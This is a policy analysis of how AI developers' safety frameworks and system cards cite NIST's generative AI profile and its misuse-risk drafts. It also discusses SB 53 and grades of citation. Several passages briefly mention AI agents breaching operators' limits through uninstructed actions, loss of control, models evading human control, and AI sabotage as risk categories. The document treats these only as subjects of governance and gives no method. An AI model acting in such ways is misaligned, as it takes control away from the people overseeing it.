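# Citations of NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) and Misuse-Risk Drafts (AI 800-1) by AI Developers, Evaluators and Industry Bodies

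## The two NIST documents and what a citation of them can show

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurements, technical standards and guidance. In July 2024 it released two voluntary guidance documents on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or code. The Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) describes risks and suggests actions for any organization that builds or uses such systems. The other document, a draft numbered AI 800-1, covers the narrower danger of someone deliberately misusing a very capable model to cause serious harm. NIST issued a second draft of AI 800-1 in January 2025.

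AI developers, outside evaluators and industry bodies mention NIST in their published documents. A mention may mean that a company rebuilt its tests around a NIST text, or only that someone added a familiar name to a list of references. To tell the difference, readers need to know what the NIST texts contain, how much of that content appears nowhere else, and when each part was published.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

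Both documents refer to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF, numbered AI 100-1), a voluntary framework published in January 2023 for managing the risks of any AI system. It has four functions. Govern covers an organization's policies and lines of responsibility. In Map, the organization works out the setting in which a system will operate and what could go wrong there. In Measure, it tests and tracks those risks, and in Manage, it chooses which to treat first and how. NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, such as "Govern 1.1", which covers legal and regulatory requirements.

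A bank that screens loan applications and a laboratory that trains the most capable language models can both organize their work under the AI RMF's four functions. So can almost any developer that writes policies, tests its models and fixes the problems it finds. A reference to the AI RMF alone therefore provides little information about how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities.

### AI 600-1, the Generative AI Profile

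Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to have NIST write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. NIST published it in 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, usually known by its subtitle. A NIST profile applies the framework's functions, categories and subcategories to a particular setting or technology. This one is "cross-sectoral", meaning that it covers uses of generative AI that many industries share.

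NIST sorts the risks into twelve categories:

- CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Confabulation: false content that a system presents with confidence, often called hallucination.
- Dangerous, violent or hateful content: incitement, threats, and encouragement of self-harm or crime.
- Data privacy: leaks, unauthorized use or de-anonymization of personal data.
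- Environmental impacts: damage to ecosystems from heavy use of computing power.
- Harmful bias or homogenization: discrimination, uneven performance between groups or languages, and outputs that grow too much alike.
- Human-AI configuration: over-reliance on a system, emotional entanglement with it, or an aversion to it.
- Information integrity: cheap production of content that suits disinformation campaigns.
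- Information security: easier hacking, phishing and malware, and new openings for attacks on AI systems themselves.
- Intellectual property: unauthorized copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets.
- Obscene, degrading or abusive content: synthetic child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images of adults.
- Value chain and component integration: third-party parts and data whose origin nobody can trace.

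The tests that leading developers run for catastrophic misuse overlap mainly with two of the profile's twelve risks, CBRN and information security. On CBRN, NIST reported from studies available in mid-2024 that language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offers. It also restricted the profile to risks with an existing base of evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. The suggested actions mostly address governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and incident disclosure, the four subjects that a public working group had taken up. AI 600-1 therefore offers little support for, say, a test of whether a model can evade human control.

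NIST attaches the suggested actions to subcategories of the AI RMF and numbers each one. In the code GV-1.1-001, GV stands for Govern, 1.1 for the subcategory and 001 for the action's place within that subcategory. This action suggests that organizations develop and use generative AI in line with applicable law. LatticeFlow AI's *NIST / AI 600-1 GenAI Profile*, a page in the vendor's catalogue of frameworks, gives the total as more than 200.

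A developer that changed a procedure because of one action in AI 600-1 can easily identify that action by its ten-character code. Citing only "NIST AI 600-1" leaves the action unspecified. But even a precise code doesn't prove that the document influenced the developer. GV-1.1-001, for example, concerns compliance with the law, and companies were already complying, or said they were, well before the document was published in July 2024. Any of them could now cite that code to describe what its legal department already did.

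### AI 800-1, the misuse-risk drafts

The US AI Safety Institute, which was then NIST's centre for advanced AI, wrote AI 800-1. The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), takes its subject from the same executive order. Developers train a foundation model on broad data, and others can adapt it to many purposes. The model counts as "dual-use" if it has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs well, or could easily be made to, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health and safety. The misuse NIST considers includes weapons development, cyber-attacks and the generation of child sexual abuse material.

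NIST wrote chiefly for the initial developers of such models, on the ground that they know most about a model's design and baseline capabilities and control how it first reaches other people. It set them seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse risk.
2. Plan to manage it.
3. Protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary.
4. Measure the misuse risk of deploying the model.
5. Mitigate that risk before deployment.
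6. Monitor misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the organization manages misuse risk.

NIST divides each objective into practices, and gives each practice recommendations and examples of documentation that could show whether a developer carried it out. For example, Practice 1.3, on risk assessment, has the developer start from its "threat profiles", which are accounts of who might misuse the model, through what chain of tasks and to what harm. For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. One recommendation is to compare the model with the tools an attacker already has. The documentation consists of the assessments and, where the information is available, a comparison of the developer's past predictions with the real impact of "proxy models", which are deployed models with capabilities similar to the planned model's.

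The documentation items matter because they describe the records a developer would leave if it followed the guidance closely. But NIST lets developers meet the objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate and proportionate" to the risk, and substitute other practices if they explain why these work as well. Because the guidance is so permissive, it is hard for a developer to clearly violate it, and hard for an outsider to establish that anyone is following it.

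NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, dates the second draft of AI 800-1 to 15 January 2025. It describes five main additions that NIST made after more than 70 experts commented on the July 2024 version.

The first is an appendix on evaluation, which surveys existing approaches to measuring misuse risk. Where NIST was collecting methods already in use, a developer whose tests resemble the appendix may have been a source for it. NIST also added an appendix on chemical and biological misuse and another on cyber misuse. The chemical and biological appendix takes up about sixteen pages, as many as the whole section of objectives and practices, so there is now much more detail that a developer could adopt and an outsider could recognize.

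Throughout the draft, NIST gave more weight to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what malicious people can already do without it. NIST also adapted the guidance to open models, whose weights anyone can download, so that their developers could apply it in proportion to the risk. It added material for others in the AI supply chain, including cloud providers, platforms that host models, app stores and third-party evaluators. The draft directs evaluators to Objectives 1, 4, 5 and 6, so their reports can cite specific objectives.

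The dates of these additions can rule them out as the source of a company's practice. For example, a company that adopted a biological test in autumn 2024 cannot have taken it from an appendix that NIST published in January 2025.

### Status in December 2026

AI 600-1 appears unchanged since NIST published it. In August 2026, NIST's citation record for the profile (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) still gave the text of 26 July 2024. The AI RMF's name is also unchanged. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), listed it as the "AI Risk Management Framework" after an update on 30 September 2026.

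AI 800-1 is most likely still a draft, but its status is harder to establish. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft came out. A March 2026 copy of NIST's announcement still presented the text as a second draft, with comments open until March 2025. This is only weak evidence that it is still a draft, since an agency can leave an old announcement unchanged after it finishes a document. According to a note added to BABL AI's *NIST Releases New Framework to Address Risks of Generative AI*, NIST released a final AI 800-1 in mid-2025. But NIST's page doesn't mention such a release, and one search of the news from April 2026 onward found no announcement of a final version. Anyone who cites AI 800-1 as a finished standard is probably mistaken about its status.

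The centre behind the drafts has changed its name twice. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* still used that name when it reported a NIST announcement of 29 May 2026. By October 2026 the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order had directed executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. Anyone looking for the centre's influence in developers' documents needs to search for all three names.

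If NIST ever publishes a final text on misuse risk, its number and title may differ from those of the drafts. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft on attacks against machine-learning systems under the number SP 2400-102e2026, which doesn't include "AI".

### The October 2026 incident practices

CAISSI's newest guidance for developers is based on a different family of NIST documents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published jointly by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, contains ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. National Law Review dates it to 16 October.

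It covers what the agencies call a control incident, in which an AI agent breaches its operator's limits by taking significant actions that nobody instructed. If an attacker used a malicious prompt to trick the agent into the action, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. AI 800-1, by contrast, covers people who deliberately use a model to cause harm.

In their introduction, NIST, NSA and CISA name two foundations, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 and SP 800-61r3, its guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, but neither AI 600-1 nor AI 800-1. Many individual practices have a Cybersecurity Framework tag, such as PR.AA-05 for giving agents access only to what their task requires. ExecutiveGov adds a third reference, NIST IR 8587, on protecting the digital tokens that prove a user's identity. So a developer that tightens its containment of agents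 in late 2026 and credits NIST may well be following cybersecurity guidance, and the credit would not be evidence that it used either of the two 2024 texts.

The two families may become less distinct. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to adapt SP 800-61 to AI and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

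### Four grades of citation

Citations of AI 600-1 and AI 800-1 differ in how much they show about what the citing organization does. They fall into four grades: those that only name the document, those that map the organization's practices to it, those that say a practice was derived from it, and those that point to a change in method that can be traced to it. A hypothetical developer, Larch, could make all four kinds.

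Suppose Larch's safety framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, contains the sentence "We draw on leading guidance, including NIST AI 800-1." This is a name-only citation. It doesn't connect the NIST text to any particular practice, and it shows only that someone at Larch knew of the text and saw some advantage in naming it. That advantage can be legal. A National Law Review article on the October 2026 practices predicts that voluntary guidance of this sort will become a benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to want NIST cited.

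Larch next publishes a table in which one row matches its red-teaming (attacks on its own safeguards) with Practice 4.2 of AI 800-1. This mapping shows that somebody read the guidance closely enough to find the relevant practice. If Larch has been red-teaming since 2023, it added the NIST label to something it already did. Published mappings have the same limit. Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* matches AI 600-1 to an existing catalogue of controls. Its row for GV-1.1-001 lists the control CPL-01 with the relation "intersects with", which means that their content overlaps but doesn't show which came first or whether either caused the other. Empty rows would be more interesting, because if Larch found it had nothing to put beside a practice and then built something, the mapping would have started a change.

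In a later framework, Larch writes, "We introduced our forecast review on the basis of Practice 1.3 in NIST AI 800-1." This is a claim about cause, and it deserves more weight than a table because a colleague or former employee could expose it if it were false. It is still a company's account of its own motives, and companies like to be seen following government guidance. The October 2026 practices contain a real example from government, where the three agencies write that their practices draw from and build on existing cybersecurity guidance. Readers can use the tags to check that the content agrees with that guidance, but they have only the agencies' word for how the practices were drafted.

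A traceable changed method requires more evidence than someone's word. The change must be to a test, a safeguard or a decision rule; a new heading in a report does not qualify. Larch's forecast review is a decision rule. Before each new model, the company compares its earlier predictions of misuse with what happened after release, and if the predictions were too low, it doubles the number of capability tests during training. Four tests determine whether a change can be attributed to NIST.

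1. The practice was absent before. Larch's reports on its 2023 and 2024 models contain no such comparison, and its earlier frameworks have no such rule. Silence in published documents is imperfect evidence, since Larch may have done the work privately, but an archived earlier version that does contain the practice settles the matter against NIST.
2. It is specific to the NIST text. A comparison of past predictions with the real impact of similar models is among the documentation items for Practice 1.3, and it is unusual enough to point somewhere. "We red-team our models" would fail, because a developer could have learned that from a dozen places.
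3. It came after the NIST text. The clock starts with the first public draft that contains the passage, which may be July 2024 or January 2025. Larch adopted its rule in autumn 2025, late enough for either.
4. No other cause explains it better. A new state law, a customer's contract, an embarrassing incident or a rival's published method could each have produced the same rule. Suppose that Larch has released the internal proposal for the rule, and that the proposal quotes the NIST passage and mentions no other reason. Then it passes. Had the rule taken effect in the same month as a law that required it, the law would be the better explanation, even if Larch had borrowed NIST's wording to comply.

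The fourth test is the hardest for outsiders to verify, because developers seldom publish the memos in which they argue for a change. NIST may therefore have had influence that nobody can trace. For example, an engineer could use AI 800-1 to improve an evaluation without citing the document. If a citation reaches only a lower grade, it is unproven whether NIST changed anything.

### Lookalikes

Several references look like citations of the two texts but refer to other documents. The most common confusion is between AI 800-1 and NIST's Special Publication 800 series (SP 800), its long-running series on computer security. SP 800-171, which looks much like AI 800-1 in a list of references, is a standard for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' systems and does not cover the misuse of models. A company that meets it may protect its model weights better as a result, but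 it has not assessed what its model could help an attacker do. NIST keeps the two kinds of guidance separate. In AI 800-1, it refers developers to SP 800-53 for security practices and to SP 800-30 for risk assessment.

A citation of the AI RMF is not a citation of AI 600-1, but the two are easy to confuse. The profile's full title begins with "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework", so a bibliography that drops the subtitle appears to cite the framework itself. The number and year distinguish the framework (AI 100-1, 2023) from the profile (AI 600-1, 2024). "NIST RMF", without "AI", is also ambiguous because NIST has an older Risk Management Framework for information system security.

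Contact with CAISI is also weak evidence that a developer uses the centre's guidance. MeriTalk describes CAISI as the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier AI models. A developer's report that CAISI tested its model describes work done by government staff, whereas AI 800-1 covers the developer's own work, from the first threat profile to monitoring for misuse after release. A company could submit all its models for testing without having read the draft. Membership of NIST's AI consortium, which grew to more than 280 organizations, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, is no stronger evidence. Members contribute expertise, products, data or models, which a company can do without changing how it tests its own models.

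## What developers' safety and compliance frameworks cite

Safety frameworks are where developers would most naturally credit NIST for how they handle dangerous capabilities. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for such capabilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the twelve developers that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

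SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most powerful AI models, requires large developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a separate compliance framework to meet this requirement and kept their voluntary policies. xAI named its newest framework after the statute's term for such a document.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), xAI's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (xAI, 2026; in effect from 30 June) and Anthropic's transparency page on its voluntary commitments (updated 23 July 2026) all name NIST's AI RMF. The OpenAI and Anthropic documents mention neither AI 600-1 nor AI 800-1. The xAI framework does not mention either one in its introduction or in its sections on risk, safeguards, security and incidents.

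| Document | Date | NIST text named | Practice tied to it | Grade of citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | AI RMF | None; the company's approach in general | Name-only |
| xAI, Frontier AI Framework, introduction | 30 June 2026 | AI RMF | "Benchmarks and safeguards", none specified | Name-only |
| xAI, Frontier AI Framework, security section | 30 June 2026 | SP 800-171 Rev. 3 | Information security, including protection of model weights | Claimed derivation, but from a computer-security standard |
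| Anthropic, transparency page | 23 July 2026 | AI RMF and its playbook | None; describes Anthropic's contributions to NIST | Name-only |

### SB 53's clause on standards

The governor approved the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies in full to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten matters, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The Legislature named no standard in this clause, and its definitions don't explain what makes a standard "national". The clause requires a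 developer to describe its approach to incorporating standards, but not to adopt any particular one.

The Legislature did not name specific standards, but commentators soon did. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* summarizes the duty as outlining alignment with recognized standards and gives the AI RMF as its example. A National Law Review article on SB 53 advises companies to align their frameworks with established standards "such as NIST AI 600-1 or ISO/IEC 42001". ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the management systems organizations use to govern their development and use of AI.

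OpenAI and xAI each name ISO/IEC 42001, as that article suggests, but they pair it with the AI RMF rather than AI 600-1. Neither company explains the choice. One plausible reason is that both companies' frameworks deal with loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, and NIST left speculative risks of that sort out of AI 600-1. The AI RMF is general enough to accommodate any risk.

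AI 800-1 is a closer match in subject, but it is hard to call a standard. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), an Oxford memo that compares five developers' frameworks with international risk management standards, describes such standards as documents produced by consensus, approved by a recognized body and reviewed every few years. AI 800-1 fits that description poorly because it is most likely still a public draft. A lawyer choosing a national standard to cite in a compliance document has good reason to prefer a finished text.

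The penalties may also discourage detail. Under the section of the law reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15*, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promised to carry out Practice 1.3 of AI 800-1, on risk assessment, before each release could breach that promise, whereas calling its approach "informed by" the AI RMF commits it to almost nothing specific. The same law therefore gives companies a reason to mention a standard and a reason to stay vague about what they took from it. This would explain the wording that OpenAI and xAI used, though how much it influenced any legal department is a guess.

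### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

This document is both OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and the public summary that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for. OpenAI still uses its older Preparedness Framework, which it reserves for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

OpenAI refers to NIST in the introduction, where it describes its approach to frontier risk as "informed by emerging national and international AI risk management standards" and lists ISO 42001, NIST's AI RMF and frontier safety laws. It also credits industry best practices and METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies. The chapters on risk assessment, security, reporting, outside experts, internal responsibility and updates don't mention NIST.

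OpenAI also doesn't organize those chapters under the AI RMF's four functions or cite any of the framework's categories or subcategories.

The influence of other sources is much easier to trace. OpenAI defines severe harm as more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damage from a single incident. This closely follows SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. In the second of OpenAI's three tiers for chemical and biological risk, a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. The "High" threshold in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes, used the same phrase and baseline. The third tier likewise repeats the older "Critical" threshold. Readers can trace both tiers to the earlier text without a footnote, but they can't trace any comparable passage to the AI RMF.

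The framework also resembles AI 800-1 in places, although OpenAI doesn't cite the draft. When OpenAI assesses a new model, it draws on insights from models it has already deployed, which is close to the use of "proxy models" in Practice 1.3. An outside analyst could also match OpenAI's threat models to Objective 1, its encryption of model weights to Objective 3, its capability evaluations to Objective 4 and its monitoring after release to Objective 6. That mapping wouldn't show that OpenAI's staff had read the draft.

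The 2021 baseline's resemblance to NIST's second draft is weak evidence of where the idea came from. The baseline is meant to isolate what a model adds to what people could already do, which is the marginal risk that NIST emphasized in that draft. Google DeepMind also measures additional harm against a baseline without generative AI, and Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, according to the excerpts that METR collected. Three rival companies express this idea in different ways, so it isn't distinctive enough to identify where any of them got it.

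OpenAI is much more specific about security. It says that its information security and privacy program aligns with four ISO standards (27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701), and it supports the program with SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. It also lists ISO 27001 certification among the ways it validates its security controls. OpenAI therefore ties the standard to a practice when it has a certificate to cite. NIST has no certification scheme for the AI RMF, so readers have to take a company's word that it follows the framework.

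OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once every twelve months, considering "new industry best practices and standards" among other things. It also promises to publish a changelog, with its reasons, within 30 days of any material update. If a later NIST text on misuse led OpenAI to change a test or safeguard described in the framework, the changelog would be the first place to look for better evidence of NIST's influence.

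### xAI's Frontier AI Framework

xAI makes a stronger claim about the AI RMF. Having named it together with ISO/IEC 42001, the company writes: "We evaluate these during annual reviews and integrate them into benchmarks and safeguards." Taken at face value, this is a claim that NIST's work has changed how xAI tests and protects its models. It would count as a claimed derivation if xAI named one benchmark or one safeguard that came about in this way.

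xAI's framework doesn't name a standard, and its later sections don't suggest one. xAI describes benchmarks for three areas. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the benchmarks measure what a model can do and how well it resists helping. For loss of control, xAI adds simulated deployments in a closed environment and monitoring after release. For cyber-attacks, it measures capability, refusals and the detection of malicious intent. xAI says it regularly checks whether its benchmarks in each area are adequate, partly by comparing them with others it could use, but it doesn't mention NIST when explaining how it chooses its tests. Its main safeguards against malicious use are training models to decline harmful requests, giving them high-priority instructions, and filtering queries with classifiers. xAI doesn't connect any of these safeguards with a standard.

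It is also unclear what integrating the AI RMF into a benchmark would involve. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a way of scoring them. Under the AI RMF, an organization is meant to choose suitable measures and track them, but the framework contains no tasks, scores or thresholds. ISO/IEC 42001 is about how an organization manages AI. Perhaps xAI means that its yearly review of benchmarks satisfies the AI RMF's Measure function. That would be mapping a practice to the framework, quite possibly one xAI followed anyway, rather than integrating the framework into a benchmark.

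AI 800-1, with its technical appendices, is the one NIST text on AI with material that a developer could put into a test. xAI says its own focus is particularly on malicious use, so it is odd that the company named the general framework and not the draft about its main concern. The draft is unfinished, which might explain the choice, or xAI might be unfamiliar with it.

xAI's security section has the most specific NIST citation in any of the three companies' documents, because it names a NIST text and says which safeguards came from it. xAI says that it has implemented information security standards "adopted based on the NIST 800-171 Rev.3 framework", supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations. Among these safeguards, xAI encrypts its model weights, limits each employee's access according to their role, and monitors its systems continuously so that nobody can copy the weights out without permission.

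SP 800-171 is a computer-security standard, so xAI's reference to it is not evidence that the company used either of the 2024 texts. AI 800-1 refers developers to SP 800-53 instead. NIST derived much of SP 800-171 from SP 800-53, and a company could reasonably prefer SP 800-171 because it is shorter. Still, the choice weakly suggests that xAI did not get its security standard from the misuse-risk draft. For instance, a company that wants federal contracts may need to meet SP 800-171 regardless of its views on AI misuse.

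### Anthropic's transparency page and compliance framework

When Anthropic mentions the AI RMF, it describes its own influence on the framework. The company says that it works with NIST "to strengthen its AI Risk Management Framework". It contributes findings from its safety research to the framework's playbook and answers NIST's requests for information, including one on the security of AI agents.

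The sentence appears under a heading on advancing global technical standards, next to Anthropic's work with the Cloud Security Alliance and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. At the end of each topic on the page, Anthropic lists the voluntary commitments that the work relates to. For this topic, they are the G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct, the Seoul AI Business Pledge and the Trusted Tech Alliance. Anthropic presents its help to NIST as evidence that it keeps its promises to others. None of the commitments listed on the page is to follow a NIST document.

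The page also says that CAISI has tested Anthropic's models, which is contact with the centre and not use of its guidance.

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that its AI management system had received accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001. An outside body had therefore examined Anthropic's policies and processes against a published standard, which is stronger evidence than any of the three companies offers for its use of the AI RMF. The certification covers management, so a certified company could still have a weak test for biological misuse.

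Anthropic's document for SB 53 is its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. Anthropic's announcement said the framework covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, AI sabotage and loss of control, as well as the protection of model weights and the response to safety incidents. By July 2026, Anthropic's transparency page also listed harmful manipulation, so anyone searching the framework for NIST's name needs to record which version they searched. The announcement doesn't mention NIST. In it, Anthropic says much of the framework "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years" and traces those practices to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework from 2023. The first version of that policy came out ten months before NIST published AI 600-1 and the first draft of AI 800-1.

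It is not yet established which standards Anthropic's compliance framework cites. The framework presumably has a passage on standards, because SB 53 requires one, and if Anthropic cites AI 600-1 or AI 800-1 in any policy, that passage is the most likely place. The other place to check is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, but its wording on NIST is not yet established either. For now, Anthropic can be counted as a developer that names the AI RMF on a policy page, but not as one whose frameworks ignore the 2024 texts.

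### The other nine developers

The same caution applies, more strongly, to the remaining developers on METR's list. Nobody should read their absence from the table as silence about NIST, because whether they cite AI 600-1 or AI 800-1 is still an open question. These are the documents that a search would have to cover, in the versions current in late 2025:

- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0
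- Meta's Frontier AI Framework
- Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework
- Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework
- NVIDIA's Frontier AI Risk Assessment
- Cohere's Secure AI Frontier Model Framework
- G42's Frontier AI Safety Framework
- Naver's AI Safety Framework
- Magic's AGI Readiness Policy

METR's comparison can't fill the gap because the use of outside standards isn't among the nine elements by which it sorted the twelve policies. Those elements include capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. METR does quote outside rules for comparison, but its introduction names only the EU Code of Practice and SB 53 as sources.

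METR's summary of the risks that each policy covers suggests which developers are most likely to cite each NIST document, though it doesn't show that any of them do. Cohere and NVIDIA seem the most likely to cite AI 600-1, because its twelve risks cover discrimination and synthetic child abuse material. Cohere's framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, and NVIDIA's includes large-scale unlawful discrimination alongside weapons and cyber-attacks. METR notes that these two companies emphasize risks in particular domains and don't focus solely on catastrophe. Most of the other policies concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and AI systems that do AI research. Microsoft, Amazon, Google DeepMind and Meta seem more likely to cite AI 800-1, because they all define thresholds for weapons and cyber misuse.

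Finding no NIST citation would also mean different things for different companies. SB 53's clause on standards binds only developers above the law's limits for both computing power and revenue. For a company below either limit, both the framework and any reference to NIST in it would be voluntary. If one of the largest developers left NIST out of a framework written for SB 53, the omission would be more informative, because the developer would have chosen other standards to satisfy the clause or argued that it needed none.

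### Before and after the law

Comparing developers' frameworks from before and after SB 53 helps show whether the law led them to mention NIST. The law would be an obvious explanation for a sentence about NIST added afterwards, but it cannot be the origin of one that was already there. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of the non-profit's assessment of AI companies, lists the versions in use shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dated from 15 April 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 14 May and xAI's Risk Management Framework from 20 August. The governor approved SB 53 on 29 September, before OpenAI and xAI issued their current frameworks and Anthropic issued its compliance framework.

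Knowing whether the three earlier documents already referred to NIST would settle the question, but this has not been established for any of them. The only remaining evidence is indirect and comes from the wording of the later texts.

OpenAI probably wrote its sentences about standards to answer the Legislature's clause, which asked about national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. OpenAI cites "national and international" standards in one sentence and "industry best practices" in the next, following the clause's order and nearly repeating its words, in a document it says it designed to meet the law. Its engineers may still have consulted the AI RMF years earlier, but the sentence about national and international standards isn't evidence that they did.

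The match is looser for xAI, which names one national and one international standard and says that it evaluates them in annual reviews. That schedule fits SB 53, which requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, but it would also be normal for any company with a compliance department. xAI's framework also cites the EU Code of Practice in footnotes, and the Code could be another reason for new wording.

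Anthropic received its ISO/IEC 42001 certification more than eight months before California's governor approved SB 53, so not every developer turned to standards only in response to the law. Earlier versions of Anthropic's transparency page, archived for each half-year since January 2025, could show whether the same is true of its reference to NIST. If the copy from the first half of 2025 already contains the sentence about strengthening the AI RMF, SB 53 did not prompt it. That sentence also fits the law's question poorly, because it describes what Anthropic contributes to standards bodies rather than what it takes from standards into its framework.

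SB 53 may have a lasting effect on this kind of evidence. It requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification for the change within 30 days. A company that revises a safeguard because of NIST guidance therefore has an occasion to say so publicly, which it didn't have when NIST released its two texts in 2024.

### Stated intentions and performed tests

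Even a precise citation in a framework would not show what tests the developer went on to run or what they found. A developer writes its framework before it knows what its next model can do, and sets out the tests it intends to run and the decisions it intends to take. SB 53 covers plans and results in separate subdivisions. One requires the framework. Another requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, in which a large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

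The frameworks often do not commit developers to the steps they describe. xAI writes that it "may utilize" public and internal benchmarks to measure how far a model could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and that its evaluations "may include" human uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without a model's help. That wording would be accurate whether xAI had run many such studies or none. OpenAI similarly writes that it "may solicit" input from outside experts. A NIST citation in such a sentence would show which guidance the company had in mind for a test, but not whether it ran the test.

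The OpenAI and xAI frameworks share two consecutive, identical sentences about how each company judges the risk that remains after safeguards. The second includes the words "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI sets out tiers for cyber offence, chemical and biological threats and loss of control over several pages, but xAI defines none in its sections on identifying, analysing, accepting or mitigating risk. One company may have copied the other, or both may have used a common template. Either way, a framework can include a sentence about what "we" do without the company having adopted the practice, and the same is true of a sentence about NIST.

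Outside raters have tried to assess whether companies carry out the frameworks they publish. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), Anthropic and xAI received the highest rating, for frameworks that were published and "substantially implemented". OpenAI's implementation was rated as in progress, and the extent of Google DeepMind's and Meta's as unclear. But the institute based the highest rating on the companies' own survey answers, so the companies supplied both the frameworks and the evidence that they had carried them out.

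California's SB 53 forbids a large developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about how it implements its framework, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. However, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, says in its memo *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

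This pressure is more effective when the statement is specific. An assessor with access to xAI's systems could check whether the company meets each requirement of SP 800-171. To check the claim that xAI integrates the AI RMF into its benchmarks, the assessor would first have to ask which benchmarks, and what changed in them. A whistleblower at OpenAI who wanted to prove that the company's approach was not "informed by" the AI RMF would have to show that nobody who shaped the approach had ever used the document.

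## What system cards and model cards cite

Developers write a system card once a model is ready for release, whereas they write safety frameworks in advance. In the card, they report the tests they ran, the results and the safeguards they added. If a company had taken a test's design, baseline or pass mark from NIST, it could credit NIST beside the result.

Four cards show how three developers explain their choice of tests. The oldest is xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). The others date from autumn 2026: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In the parts listed here, the companies cite their own frameworks and policies and don't name AI 600-1, AI 800-1 or the AI RMF.

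| Card | Date | Part of the card | NIST text named there | Source of the test categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | Start of the introduction | None | xAI's own Risk Management Framework |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Overview, training data, internal deployment, model safety, jailbreaks | None | Preparedness Framework, Model Spec and safety policies |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Executive summary, on catastrophic risk, cyber-attacks and safeguards | None | Responsible Scaling Policy, Frontier Compliance Framework and Usage Policy |
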